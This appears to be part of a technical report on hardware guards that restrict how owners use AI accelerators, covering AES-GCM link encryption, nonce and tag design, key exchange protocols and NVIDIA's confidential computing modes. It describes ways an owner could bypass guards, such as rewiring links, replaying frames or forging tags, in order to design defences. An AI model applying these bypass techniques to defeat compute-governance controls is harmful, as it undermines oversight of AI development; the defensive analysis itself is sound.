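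In AES-GCM, the message number that must never repeat is also called a nonce. It is 12 bytes long and is often a counter or a random number, according to *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* (2020). On a fast link, only the counter is safe. An H100 can receive about 1.76 billion 256-byte frames a second over NVLink. If the sender chose a random nonce for each frame, the chance of a repeat would be about 1 in 4,000 after an hour and 14% after a day. A 64-bit counter would not repeat for more than 300 years at the same rate.

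The counter also prevents replay, in which an owner records valid frames and sends them again. A tag alone can't prevent this, because the tag on a copied frame is still correct. *SecDDR* (2022) makes this point about memory chips, and *CryptMPI* (2020) makes it about AES-GCM. Suppose the accelerator has just accepted frame 42. If the owner sends a recording of frame 41, the accelerator rejects it because the number is too low. If the owner relabels the recording as frame 43, the tag no longer matches, because it depends on the frame number.

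The devices should also change their session key from time to time. SPDM has messages for this, and *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023) notes that either device can start the change. Wang and colleagues' controller exchanges a new key before the nonces run out and destroys its keys when a job ends.

How often to change keys is less clear. Campagna, Maximov and Preuß Mattsson (2026), in *Galois Counter Mode with Strong Secure Tags (GCM-SST)*, a draft proposal for an improved GCM, cite guidance to make a new key after an hour or after 2^30 to 2^37 bytes. A 450 GB/s link sends even 2^37 bytes in only 0.3 seconds. They also cite a European limit on how many blocks to encrypt under one key, which the same link would take more than seven months to reach. Engineers can therefore treat the short intervals mainly as a way to limit the damage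 from a stolen key. NIST, the American standards agency, asked in its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments on the GCM and GMAC Block Cipher Modes* whether very fast links need new variants of GCM, such as one with larger blocks.

### What secrecy and tags each do

Secrecy protects the data leaving the accelerator, because a new link partner without the key receives only random-looking bits that it can't use as model weights or partial results. This is the main benefit if the guard's purpose is to protect a developer's weights.

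Secrecy without tags does much less to control how the owner uses the accelerator, because the owner wrote the programs and often knows what the encrypted messages contain. In the earlier example, the sender encrypted 0111 with the pad 1010 and sent 1101. An owner who knows that the message was 0111 can compare it with the 1101 on the wire and recover the pad. He can then encrypt any message he likes. For example, he can send 1000, which the accelerator decodes as 0010.

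This would let the owner defeat a guard without removing it. He could submit a harmless program, let the guard approve and encrypt it, and replace it on the way to the accelerator with a forbidden program of the same length. Counter-mode encryption without tags has this weakness. With tags, he would also need a correct tag for the forbidden program, and knowing the pad doesn't help him produce one.

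Tags without secrecy would be better for controlling use. The GCM standard, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), includes GMAC, which attaches tags to unencrypted data. An accelerator that required GMAC tags would still reject programs from an unapproved host. However, anybody could read its output, so an owner could pass partial results to machines outside the permitted cluster. Those machines could not send anything back, so they would be of little use in a training run.

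Petrie and Aarne also propose a scheme for guards that can't process all the traffic. The two guards share a key and a random seed that determines which blocks carry real tags and which carry fake ones, and the receiver checks a random sample of the real tags. If it effectively checked one frame in 100, a program that filled 1,000 frames would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through without a valid tag. A program that filled 100 frames would get through 37% of the time, and a single altered frame 99% of the time. Sampling is therefore reasonable against an unapproved partner that sends a lot of traffic, but weak against careful substitution of a few frames. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating the most important blocks, such as those that report computing totals. The scheme doesn't keep the traffic secret.

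### What happens to each kind of rewiring

Suppose the accelerator is in encrypted-only mode and accepts only approved partners. The owner might connect its link to any of the following.

| New connection | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary host computer | No session starts, and the accelerator ignores plain frames | The host can't prove an approved identity |
| Another accelerator with a different guard | Each accelerator rejects the other's frames | They have no session key in common |
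| An ordinary switch | The switch can deliver frames but can't read them or make new ones | It has no key |
| A device that replays recorded traffic | The accelerator rejects every frame | The frame numbers are old, or the key has changed |
| A home-made replacement guard | No session starts | It has no valid certificate |
| A genuine guard from another board | Depends on the accelerator's stored rule | A paired accelerator refuses it, while one that trusts the whole class accepts it |

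When an owner tries to connect two accelerators, both chips are genuine and can prove it. If each accelerator accepted any genuine NVIDIA chip as a partner, the owner could wire them together and leave out both guards. The rule therefore has to require a guard's approval as well as proof that the chip is genuine.

An ordinary switch is harmless for a similar reason. Two guarded accelerators that already share a key can exchange frames through it, but it can't join two clusters whose accelerators have no key in common. Some of NVIDIA's switches also do arithmetic on the data that passes through them, such as adding up partial results. Petrie and Aarne say such a switch would have to become a guarded device itself, so that it could decrypt the data, do the arithmetic and encrypt the result. Each of these switches would then hold keys that an attacker might try to extract.

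A genuine guard from another board is also of little use to the owner while it still enforces the rules. It becomes useful only if he alters it or obtains its private key.

The owner has to turn the power off to rework the board, which erases the session keys at both ends and everything in the accelerator's HBM. When the power comes back, the accelerator starts a new handshake with whatever is now connected to it. Traffic recorded before the rework is useless because it was encrypted with an old key.

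An owner might try to get around this by fitting a switchable connection in advance, letting the genuine guard complete the handshake, and then diverting the running link to his own device. The accelerator would still reject the device's frames, because the device has no copy of the session key, which never crosses the link. Losing the keys at power-off therefore helps, but the defence does not depend on it.

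### The chance of guessing a tag

An unapproved partner could still send frames with random tags and hope that one is right. The H100's 900 GB/s over NVLink counts both directions, so the partner could send at most 450 GB/s. If R is this rate in bytes per second, L the frame length in bytes, T the time in seconds and t the tag length in bits, the chance of at least one success is about

P = (R × T / L) / 2^t

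With 256-byte frames, the partner makes about 1.76 billion attempts a second, or 5.5 × 10^16 (about 2^56) a year. With a 96-bit tag, the chance of forging a frame in a year is about 2^-40, or 1 in 1.4 trillion. If the owner tried this on 10,000 accelerators at once, the chance of forging at least one frame would still be about 1 in 140 million.

GCM is slightly worse than this, because the chance of a forgery grows with the length of the message. GCM handles data in blocks of 16 bytes, so a 256-byte frame has 16 blocks, plus one that records the length. Multiplying by 17 raises the yearly chance for one accelerator to about 1 in 84 billion. Campagna and colleagues warn that GCM with a 96-bit tag limits the chance of a forgery only to 2^-39. That figure is for a single attempt, and it appears to assume the longest message that the standard allows, about 2^57 blocks. No accelerator link would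 accept a frame that long.

A more serious weakness, which Campagna and colleagues also describe, is that one successful forgery can reveal the secret number used to make the tags. The owner could then forge any number of frames until the devices changed keys. Because the first success matters far more than the average number of successes, it makes sense for the accelerator to end the session after a set number of bad tags. If it allowed 1,000 guesses and then took a second to start a new session, the owner would be limited to 1,000 guesses a second, and the yearly chance of a forgery would fall to about 2^-61, before applying the factor for length.

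The average time to the first success depends heavily on tag length. The table shows this time at 450 GB/s, ignoring the factor for length and assuming that the accelerator never ends the session.

| Tag length | One accelerator | 10,000 accelerators at once |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 2.4 seconds | Less than a millisecond |
| 48 bits | 1.9 days | 16 seconds |
| 64 bits | 330 years | 12 days |
| 96 bits | 1.4 trillion years | 140 million years |

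Campagna and colleagues say that 32-bit tags are standard for most radio links, including 5G, where low bandwidth limits the number of guesses. An accelerator link has no such limit. NIST (2024) has decided to remove support for GCM tags shorter than 96 bits, so 96 bits is a sensible minimum for the calculation. The change is not yet in force. In June and July 2026, NIST was still collecting comments and had not yet written a draft (*Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026).

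With a 96-bit tag, forgery by guessing is therefore the designer's smallest concern. An owner would have a better chance by trying to obtain a key or make the accelerator accept plain frames.

### In-path and key-issuing guards

An in-path guard is the accelerator's link partner. It shares one set of session keys with the accelerator and another with whatever lies beyond, and it decrypts and re-encrypts each frame, so it can stop the traffic at any moment. If the owner removes the guard, the accelerator has no link partner it can communicate with. The drawback is that the guard processes each byte twice, so an H100's full NVLink traffic would require about 1,800 GB/s of encryption and decryption.

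A guard that issues keys but doesn't see the traffic could still cap the size of a cluster. It could enforce a rule about the total computing power used for a model only if the accelerators accurately reported their own work.

A key-issuing guard could generate the session key and give it to both accelerators, which is simple but lets anyone who breaks into the guard read and forge the traffic between them. Alternatively, the accelerators could run their own key exchange while the guard only signs an approval. Someone who broke into that guard could approve a forbidden pairing, but couldn't read the traffic between accelerators that had made their own keys. The signed approval seems better if the accelerators can support it.

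Either way, once a session has started, an owner could disconnect the guard and leave the accelerators running on the keys they already have. Approvals therefore need a time limit that the accelerator itself enforces, perhaps by counting its own clock cycles. If each approval lasted an hour, an owner who disconnected the guard could keep the accelerators running for at most another hour, whereas Meta's Llama 3 training run took 54 days. Each approval should also include a fresh random number from the accelerator, or the owner could record one approval and reuse it forever.

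An in-path guard offers more control than a key-issuing guard, but the two can work together. On an H100, the host sends programs over PCIe at up to about 64 GB/s, which an in-path guard could handle. A key-issuing guard could restrict the much heavier NVLink traffic to approved partners. This arrangement is harder to use on Blackwell, where the CPU sends programs over the chip-to-chip link and an in-path guard would have to sit on that link instead.

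### How flexHEG devices would form a cluster

Petrie and Aarne set out a protocol for connecting many guarded accelerators. Suppose accelerators A, B and C each have a guard, and A needs to send results to B and C.

1. The operator declares a map of the network, which shows which devices can send data to which others. Each device has a unique ID.
2. A's guard reads the map and finds that it will send to B and C.
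3. A's guard looks up the public keys of B's and C's guards. In one version, it asks an outside governance system, which returns the keys with a certificate of approval and perhaps a limit on time or bandwidth. In the other version, it uses a table stored locally.
4. A's guard generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption engine for its outgoing traffic.
5. It encrypts this session key twice, once with B's public key and once with C's, and sends each copy to its recipient.
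6. B's and C's guards decrypt the session key with their private keys. They can also check that A has approval to communicate with them.
7. They load A's session key into the engines that decrypt incoming traffic.

B and C do the same for the data they send. An unapproved device can't take part because its public key isn't in the table or on the governance system's list, so no other device sends it a session key.

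The version with a governance system lets outsiders see the layout of every cluster before it starts work. The local table needs no outside service, but somebody has to compile it. The manufacturer could do this, but rival states might not trust it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring guard production publish its own table, so that others can compare the tables.

The main weakness that Petrie and Aarne identify is that A uses the same session key for all its recipients. They chose this because accelerators often send the same data to many others, and a shared key lets A encrypt it only once. But an attacker who compromises C obtains A's session key. He can use it to read data that A sent only to B, and to send B frames that appear to come from A. B's guard would accept these frames because their tags are correct.

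A separate key for each pair would prevent this, but it would require many more keys. If all 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack communicated directly, they would need 2,556 pair keys instead of 72 sender keys. A cluster of 16,000 accelerators would need about 128 million if each one communicated with every other, although few real clusters would do this. A reasonable compromise might be to use pair keys for data with one recipient and a sender key for data with many.

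Petrie and Aarne's own remedy is for A's guard to periodically sign a summary of its recent traffic with its private identity key, which C does not have. B can compare the summary with what it received and detect any forged frames, but only after they have arrived. If A signed a summary every million frames, B would have received up to 256 MB before the check, although at full speed that takes only about half a millisecond. The guards would also have to allow for frames lost in transit.

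The seven steps also do not require A's guard to sign the session key it sends. Anybody can encrypt with B's public key, so an owner's device could send B its own session key and claim to be A. The approval check in step 6 would not catch this unless the certificate or a signature was tied to that session key, so an implementation should add a signature, as SPDM does. The steps also rely on B's long-lived identity key to protect the session key. Someone who extracted B's private key years later could decrypt a recording of the encrypted session key and then the recorded traffic. Diffie–Hellman avoids this because both devices discard their secret numbers after use.

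The protocol also protects only the traffic between guards. If the guard is a separate chip, its connection to the accelerator needs its own keys or protection from the enclosure. Otherwise, an owner who opened the enclosure could connect the accelerator to an ordinary host, and the guards' session keys would not prevent this.

### Conditions for the cut-off

A rewired accelerator is cut off only if all of these conditions hold:

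1. The accelerator decrypts frames and checks tags inside its own chip or package, so that no unencrypted link crosses the board.
2. Encrypted-only mode covers every link that can carry programs or data, including management connections. It is active from the moment the accelerator starts, and the owner can't turn it off or persuade the accelerator to negotiate weaker protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* asks for something similar, namely accelerators that can refuse access to the host whatever software the host runs.
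3. The accelerator itself checks the identity of its link partner and whether that partner has approval. The owner can't change the stored rule or the public keys on which it depends.
4. Nobody can extract or copy the private identity keys of the accelerator, the guard or any other approved partner. De Freitas and colleagues assume the same of their system's private key, and say that authentication is otherwise irrelevant. Petrie and colleagues plan an enclosure that erases private keys when someone tampers with it.
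5. The devices make a new session key after every loss of power, using good random numbers. They keep it in memory that loses its contents without power and never give it to the host.
6. No message number repeats under the same key, and the receiver rejects old numbers.
7. Every frame has a tag of at least 96 bits, and the accelerator checks it before acting on the contents.
8. Approvals expire if the guard only issues keys, and the accelerator enforces the time limit.
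9. The approved partners enforce the rules. A genuine guard that forwards any program, or gives its session keys to the owner, is as good as a bypass.
10. The firmware that carries out these checks is authentic, and the owner can't replace it with an older version that lacks them.
11. Every accelerator leaves the factory with these protections already in place, so that the owner can't obtain one before anyone has paired it with a guard.

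## Checking what current link encryption provides and what it costs

The link encryption on sale today comes from confidential computing, which protects customers on a rented machine against the machine's owner. The customer, or tenant, works inside a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the owner's system software can't read it. Intel and AMD sell processors that can do this, and NVIDIA's recent GPUs extend the protection across the links to the accelerator.

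A guard processor needs most of the same parts as current link encryption, but it has to enforce rules against the accelerator's owner. For each encryption scheme, an engineer needs to know which links it encrypts, who holds the keys, whether the owner can run the accelerator without the encryption, and how much it slows the accelerator down. Owners will resist a guard that makes their data centres much slower.

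In the table, Hopper is NVIDIA's name for the generation that includes the H100. Blackwell and Vera Rubin are its successors.

| Scheme | Links it encrypts | Who holds the keys | Can the owner do without it? | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe's own encryption standard (IDE) | PCIe | The processor's security module and the device | Yes | No figure yet |
| Hopper confidential mode | PCIe, for one GPU | The tenant's driver and the GPU | Yes | More than 20% on response time in some tests |
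| Hopper Protected PCIe mode | PCIe, for eight GPUs, but not NVLink | The tenant's driver and the GPUs | Yes | No separate figure |
| Blackwell multi-GPU mode | PCIe and NVLink, for up to eight GPUs | The tenant's driver and the GPUs for PCIe; unexplained for NVLink | Yes | 1.0% to 7.5% less throughput |
| Vera Rubin rack | Every link in a 72-GPU rack, by NVIDIA's account | Probably the tenant's software, as before | Probably | Product claims only |
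| ccAI | PCIe, as far as the controller | The tenant's virtual machine and the controller | Yes, by removing the controller | 0.05% to 5.67% |

### PCIe's own encryption

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) is an optional PCIe feature in which the hardware at each end of the link encrypts and tags the traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, describes how IDE works with two other protocols. SPDM handles the handshake, and TDISP (the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) controls when the device may join a tenant's virtual machine.

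The host starts by asking the device for its identity and firmware measurements. A trusted component on the processor's side checks them against a policy and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision on whether to accept the device. If it does, the device can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, over encrypted packets.

Of these schemes, IDE is the closest to what a guard needs, because it protects the link itself and runs in hardware. However, the processor's side decides whether to trust the device, and a guard needs the reverse. The guard would also have to take the processor's place at the other end of the encrypted link. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in an NVIDIA white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, that any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU should let IDE traffic flow through. A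 switch can do this because it only has to deliver packets, but an in-path guard has to decrypt the traffic to inspect it.

Software support is recent and incomplete. Nertney and Mandakolathur list IDE as an option for Blackwell with a compatible processor, firmware and driver. But Gu and colleagues report, citing the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, that Hopper and Blackwell still supported only the older method, in which software encrypts the data. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, and its developers plan to add more. In 2025, Wang and colleagues expected the full set of compatible processors, accelerators and cloud systems to take years to mature. A data sheet that lists IDE is therefore weak evidence that a particular server can use it.

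### Hopper's confidential mode

The H100 was the first NVIDIA GPU with confidential computing. In its basic mode, one GPU serves one confidential virtual machine, and software encrypts everything sensitive that passes between them over PCIe.

When the tenant's virtual machine starts, NVIDIA's driver inside it opens an SPDM session with a small control processor on the GPU. The two agree on a shared secret by Diffie–Hellman and derive the session keys from it. Gu and colleagues count 44 of these keys. Six protect commands, error reports and small transfers through the control processor, and another six protect traffic to a security processor. The other 32 belong to the copy engines, which move large blocks of data and have their own AES hardware.

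To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it with AES-GCM and puts it in a staging area in ordinary memory, which the owner can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, checks the tag and decrypts it into a protected region of its HBM. Results return the same way. The receiver keeps its own message counter, which prevents replay attacks. The GPU destroys the keys when it resets.

These features meet several of the conditions for cutting off a rewired accelerator, but the mode is not encrypted-only. It encrypts messages inside ordinary PCIe traffic and leaves some control information unencrypted. Gu and colleagues traced six kinds of transfer on an H100 and found that the driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the control processor but left most of the bookkeeping around them exposed. Someone who controls the host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands, but could not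 write new ones.

Programs and model weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running code on its GPUs. This path matters most to a guard, but Gu and colleagues could not inspect it because CUDA's main components are closed source. They could see that CUDA fetched the right kinds of keys, but they label their account of how it uses them as speculation. Anyone relying on the mode to control programs would need NVIDIA to document that path or open it for audit.

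The mode also restricts other ways into the chip. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU limits the server's management controller to anonymous health information and disables a debugging port. Gu and colleagues tested another route by reading all 4.2 million addresses in the window through which a host accesses the H100's control registers. The share that returned a value fell from 7.94% with the mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses, with it on. NVIDIA does not publish what those remaining addresses do.

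### NVLink on Hopper and Blackwell

Protected PCIe mode extends Hopper's protection to a server with eight GPUs and four NVLink switches, all assigned to one virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA presentation, attribute the lack of NVLink encryption to performance.

On an H100, the mode encrypts only PCIe, which provides 128 GB/s of the module's 1,028 GB/s of external bandwidth, or about 12%. A tenant might accept this, since an eavesdropper would need unusual equipment to read NVLink. The gap is much worse for a guard, because the accelerators would accept unencrypted NVLink traffic from any compatible partner. An owner could therefore leave an in-path guard on PCIe alone and still use NVLink to join the GPUs into a larger cluster than the rules allow.

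Blackwell closes this gap for small groups of GPUs. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report in April 2025, NVIDIA had only suggested that Blackwell might encrypt NVLink. By August, Nertney and Mandakolathur had described a mode that encrypts it for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, though they do not explain how the GPUs agree on their NVLink keys. Gu and colleagues, who tested only the H100, reason that each pair of GPUs would need its own key, or 28 keys for eight GPUs. The sender would encrypt the data into an unprotected part of its memory, and the receiver would copy it from there and decrypt it. A guard that issues keys would have to intervene where the GPUs agree on them, so how they agree is one of the first things its designer would need NVIDIA to disclose.

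The limit of eight GPUs excludes the largest Blackwell machines. NVIDIA's confidential modes require a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, but the NVL72 rack uses NVIDIA's Grace CPU. In a technical post on its newer Rubin platform, NVIDIA lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace. This implies that the chip-to-chip link, which carries the programs in a Blackwell rack, has no equivalent protection.

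### The claims for Vera Rubin

NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 at CES in January 2026. The rack joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them, including all of NVLink. NVIDIA calls it the first trusted environment to cover a whole rack. Unlike the Grace CPU, Vera supports confidential computing, so the protection can extend to the link between the CPU and the GPUs.

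If the claims hold, Vera Rubin would be the first rack in which a guard's designer could use existing encryption on every important link. It would also show that encryption can keep up with very fast links. Each Rubin GPU has 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, four times the H100's, and the rack has about 259 TB/s in total. But the claims are product descriptions, and "every bus" doesn't make clear whether the NVLink switches hold keys that an attacker might extract.

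Traffic between racks needs separate encryption, and a large training run would use many racks. NVIDIA is planning a site in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 380 racks. According to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, NVIDIA's networking software can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second. The article also lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers as adopters of NVIDIA's confidential computing. These providers own the machines and offer the feature because their customers want it. Owners would need a different incentive to accept a guard that restricts them.

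### What the slowdowns measure

The highest figure in the table is for the H100. Wang and colleagues cite two studies that found its confidential mode added more than 20% to measures such as the time to complete a response. Wang's team is promoting a rival design, ccAI, but reports that the H100 and ccAI lost similar amounts of throughput.

NVIDIA reported a much smaller slowdown for Blackwell. It ran Qwen 3.5, a 397-billion-parameter language model, on an HGX B300 server with and without confidential computing, using 4 to 256 simultaneous requests and both short and long prompts. Confidential computing reduced throughput by between 1.0% and 7.5%. The average loss across the 14 results was 3.9%, so NVIDIA's headline claim of 98% of normal performance is slightly too high.

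At one byte per parameter, the model needs about 400 GB of memory, which is probably more than one B300 holds. The test therefore probably included encrypted NVLink traffic, although NVIDIA does not report the overhead of that encryption separately. NVIDIA measured the time before the first word of a response appears but left it out of the table. That delay includes sending the prompt to the GPU, so it might show the effect of encrypted transfers most clearly. The test covers only one model answering requests, and encryption could affect training differently because the GPUs exchange far more data.

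According to NVIDIA, most of the slowdown in answering requests comes from starting work on the GPU, and the rest from slower transfers between processor and GPU. Security adds a fixed delay to each program launch, so splitting work into many small launches slows it down more than using a few big ones. NVIDIA and its partners changed the software to launch work in larger pieces and to stop copies from holding up other tasks. An owner whose software lacks these changes is likely to see a larger slowdown than NVIDIA did.

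ccAI shows how much the implementation matters. Wang and colleagues' controller saves work by encrypting only sensitive packets. It checks the integrity of less sensitive commands without encrypting them, and lets harmless packets such as interrupts pass. Their first version exchanged messages with the host far too often. Combining those messages into batches cut response times by 87% to 90%.

In the finished version, Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, took less than 1% longer to respond when the A100 handled one request at a time, and over 5% longer with 24 or more. Some other models slowed down more even with a single request, such as a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, which slowed by 4.76%. Running the PCIe link at half speed raised the slowdown for Llama 2 from 0.68% to 4.55%. The A100's PCIe link carries about 32 GB/s each way, half the H100's rate. These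 results are good evidence that an in-path guard on PCIe need not slow a single accelerator much, but they provide no evidence about a guard on NVLink, which the controller does not protect.

In ccAI, the parts that encrypt and check packets took about 80% of the controller's logic, while the filter that applies the rules took about 5%. A guard with more complicated rules would need a larger filter, but its designer should probably still worry first about encryption bandwidth.

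Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a guard that added 1% to 2% to costs in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong political support. Making up NVIDIA's average loss of 3.9% would take about 4% more GPUs. A cluster of 16,000 GPUs at $30,000 each would need roughly 640 more, costing $19 million. By these estimates, today's encryption is affordable if regulation requires it and somewhat expensive otherwise.

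### Who controls the encryption

All of these schemes assume that the tenant is honest and the owner might not be. The tenant's software negotiates the keys, checks that the GPU is genuine and decides whether to send it anything. If the owner turns the encryption off, the check fails and the tenant doesn't send its data, so the owner gains nothing. NVIDIA can therefore safely let the owner control the setting. Gu and colleagues note that the H100 can store the mode setting in a rewritable memory chip attached to the GPU, and that a change takes effect at the next reset.

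An owner who wants to use the H100 himself can therefore leave the mode off, and the GPU will accept unencrypted traffic from any host. He could then bypass a guard on the circuit board, regardless of the chip's encryption hardware.

Forcing the server's owner to turn the encryption on would not help much. He could start a confidential virtual machine on his own server, install NVIDIA's driver and become his own tenant. The driver would negotiate keys with the GPU as it does for a paying customer. Gu and colleagues did something similar for their research, running their own virtual machines with driver code they had modified to record what it did. They did not have to break any encryption, because the scheme is meant to serve whoever runs the driver.

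A guard instead needs the accelerator to give session keys only to the guard or to partners the guard approves, and to stay in encrypted-only mode despite any setting change, reset or driver reinstall.

Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial of service from the threats that NVIDIA's mode covers, because nothing on the GPU can stop an owner from cutting the power. A tenant whose GPU refuses to work has lost a service, whereas a guard is supposed to make the accelerator refuse to work after the owner rewires it. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which is a more serious omission when the attacker owns the chip and can take it to a workshop.

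The H100 already has much of the necessary machinery, including an identity key, signed firmware, encryption engines and message counters. It also does not run CUDA programs until the tenant's software has checked the GPU and marked it as ready. If a guard took over that step, the accelerator would stay idle until the guard released it. The missing parts are a rule about which partners may unlock the accelerator and a way to make the mode permanent, for instance with a fuse that the factory blows once.

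Petrie and Aarne suggest that a manufacturer might be able to write firmware that makes existing accelerators require occasional authorisation. If firmware could also enforce the mode, the change might reach existing chips without the 3.7 to 7.9 years they estimate for new hardware. Only the manufacturer could do this, because the chip rejects firmware the manufacturer has not signed. Whether an H100 could make the setting permanent depends on details NVIDIA has not published.

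A compulsory mode would also inconvenience honest developers. Hopper's confidential mode turns off the performance counters that programmers use to speed up their code, because the counters could reveal what a tenant is doing. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. A guard could also allow the counters, since they leak information but do not let an unapproved host send programs.

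### Counting the cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing it would take to encrypt an H100's traffic. The H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. AES with a 256-bit key takes 14 rounds of about four operations per byte, which they approximate as 50 operations per byte. The GCM tag adds about 25 more, for a total of 75.

At 75 operations per byte, encrypting all 900 GB/s of NVLink traffic would take 6.75 × 10^13 operations a second, or about 3% of the H100's capacity.

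| Traffic | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3.4% |
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10^14 | 11.4% |

Petrie and Aarne's printed calculation for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory bandwidth, 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11% again. Their stated result of 0.5% is still right, because it follows from the 128 GB/s they give for PCIe elsewhere.

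The estimate covers one end of each link. An in-path guard on NVLink would add 1,800 GB/s, bringing the total to 2,700 GB/s, which is equivalent to about 10% of an H100. A key-issuing guard avoids this addition.

The 3% figure would be too low if the accelerator had to encrypt in software. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on circuits that multiply and add matrices, but AES swaps bytes according to a table, shuffles them and combines them with parts of the key. That work would fall to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which manage about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second. NVLink encryption needs 67.5 trillion, so it would occupy all of them if each step took one operation. Programmers could reduce the load by handling several bytes at once, but it would probably still be well above 3%.

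Dedicated engines avoid this problem. An AES engine can have a separate circuit for each of the 14 rounds, arranged like an assembly line. A new 16-byte block enters on every clock cycle while earlier blocks move on to the next round. At a billion cycles a second, one engine encrypts 16 GB/s. An H100 would need eight engines for PCIe and about 57 for NVLink, counting both directions. They would use chip area and power but leave the arithmetic units free for AI work.

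Petrie and Aarne note that solid-state drives and network cards commonly contain such engines, though usually for lower bandwidths. They add that designers can build dedicated hardware to leak less information through side effects such as timing.

Even with encryption engines, a 12-byte tag on each 256-byte frame uses about 4.5% of the link's capacity. One tag for every eight frames would use only 0.6%, but the accelerator would have to hold all 2,048 bytes until the tag arrived before acting on any of them. Those bytes arrive in less than 5 billionths of a second at 450 GB/s, so sharing a tag among a few frames seems worthwhile.

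### Why nonces have to count upwards

Software often picks nonces (message numbers that must not repeat) at random, which is reasonable for a program that sends a few thousand messages. The usual rule is to change the key after 2^32 frames, about 4.3 billion.

The limit comes from the number of pairs of frames that could share a nonce. Among n frames there are about n²/2 pairs, and two random 96-bit nonces match with probability 2^-96. For 2^32 frames, the chance of a repeat is therefore about 2^63/2^96 = 2^-33, or 1 in 8.6 billion. Doubling the number of frames quadruples the risk.

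At 256 bytes each, 2^32 frames total about 1.1 terabytes, which an H100 sends over NVLink in about 2.4 seconds at 450 GB/s. A link that changed keys every 2^32 frames would need about 35,000 new keys a day. A counter does not repeat a value until it has used all of them.

| Link, in one direction | Bandwidth | Random nonces reach the limit in | A 64-bit counter runs out in |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 PCIe | 64 GB/s | 17 seconds | 2,300 years |
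| H100 NVLink | 450 GB/s | 2.4 seconds | 330 years |
| Rubin NVLink | 1,800 GB/s | 0.6 seconds | 83 years |

The Rubin row assumes that NVIDIA's 3.6 TB/s counts both directions, as its H100 figure does.

A 64-bit counter leaves 32 bits of the nonce free, which the designer can use to label the sender. Without a label, two devices that shared a key and both started counting at 1 would immediately repeat each other's nonces. The same would happen inside a single H100 if its 18 NVLink links shared a key and kept separate counts. NVIDIA's copy engines avoid part of the problem by using different keys for data entering and leaving the GPU.

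Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces a key automatically before the nonces run out, and that users can change the default policy. Tenants can be trusted with that choice because their own data is at stake. On a guarded accelerator the user may be the attacker, so the chip should set the policy itself.

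## Testing the conditions on which the cut-off depends

Most of the conditions for cutting off a rewired accelerator concern the accelerator, so an assessor can't confirm them by examining the guard processor. The assessor needs the manufacturer's design documents, test chips and factory records, some of which the manufacturer will consider trade secrets.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* asks organisations to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. These tests are a starting point, but the buyer of a guarded accelerator may be the adversary, so an assessor who works for the regulator or the treaty's members should choose the sample and run the tests.

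The right sample size depends on the fault. A design flaw is present in every chip, so testing a handful can reveal it, but tampering may affect only a few. If someone has altered 100 accelerators out of 10,000, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only ten are altered, the chance falls to 26%, and the assessor would have to test about 2,600 to restore it to 95%. Ten could be enough to bridge two separate clusters, a risk that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes. It therefore makes sense to run quick electronic tests on every device and keep the slow or destructive ones for a sample.

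### Encrypted-only mode from the factory and after every reset

If an accelerator ever accepts unencrypted frames, its owner can wait for or cause that moment and bypass the encryption. But the accelerator has to accept some, because two devices have no shared key until they finish their handshake, so the handshake must be unencrypted. It may also need to load firmware before the handshake. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver puts some of the H100's firmware in unprotected memory, and that the GPU copies it from there and checks its signature before running it.

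A workable encrypted-only mode therefore has a locked state and a session state:

1. After any reset, the accelerator is locked. It accepts only the signals that start the link, firmware with a valid signature, and handshake messages.
2. When an approved partner completes the handshake, the accelerator opens a session. It now accepts only frames with valid tags.
3. If the power fails, the link drops, an approval expires or too many bad tags arrive, the accelerator erases its session keys and memory and locks itself again.

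The accelerator has no state in which it runs programs from unencrypted frames. Any fault should return it to the locked state, because an owner could deliberately cause a fault to exploit a fallback meant to keep customers' machines running.

The assessor first asks the manufacturer to list every way the chip can restart, such as a cold start, a reset by the host, recovery from an error or a firmware update. After each kind of restart, an ordinary test host sends unencrypted programs and data over each link, under every setting the owner can change. Six kinds of restart, five links and ten settings make 300 combinations, which a test machine can run without supervision. The accelerator passes if no program starts, nothing in its memory changes and it returns no data.

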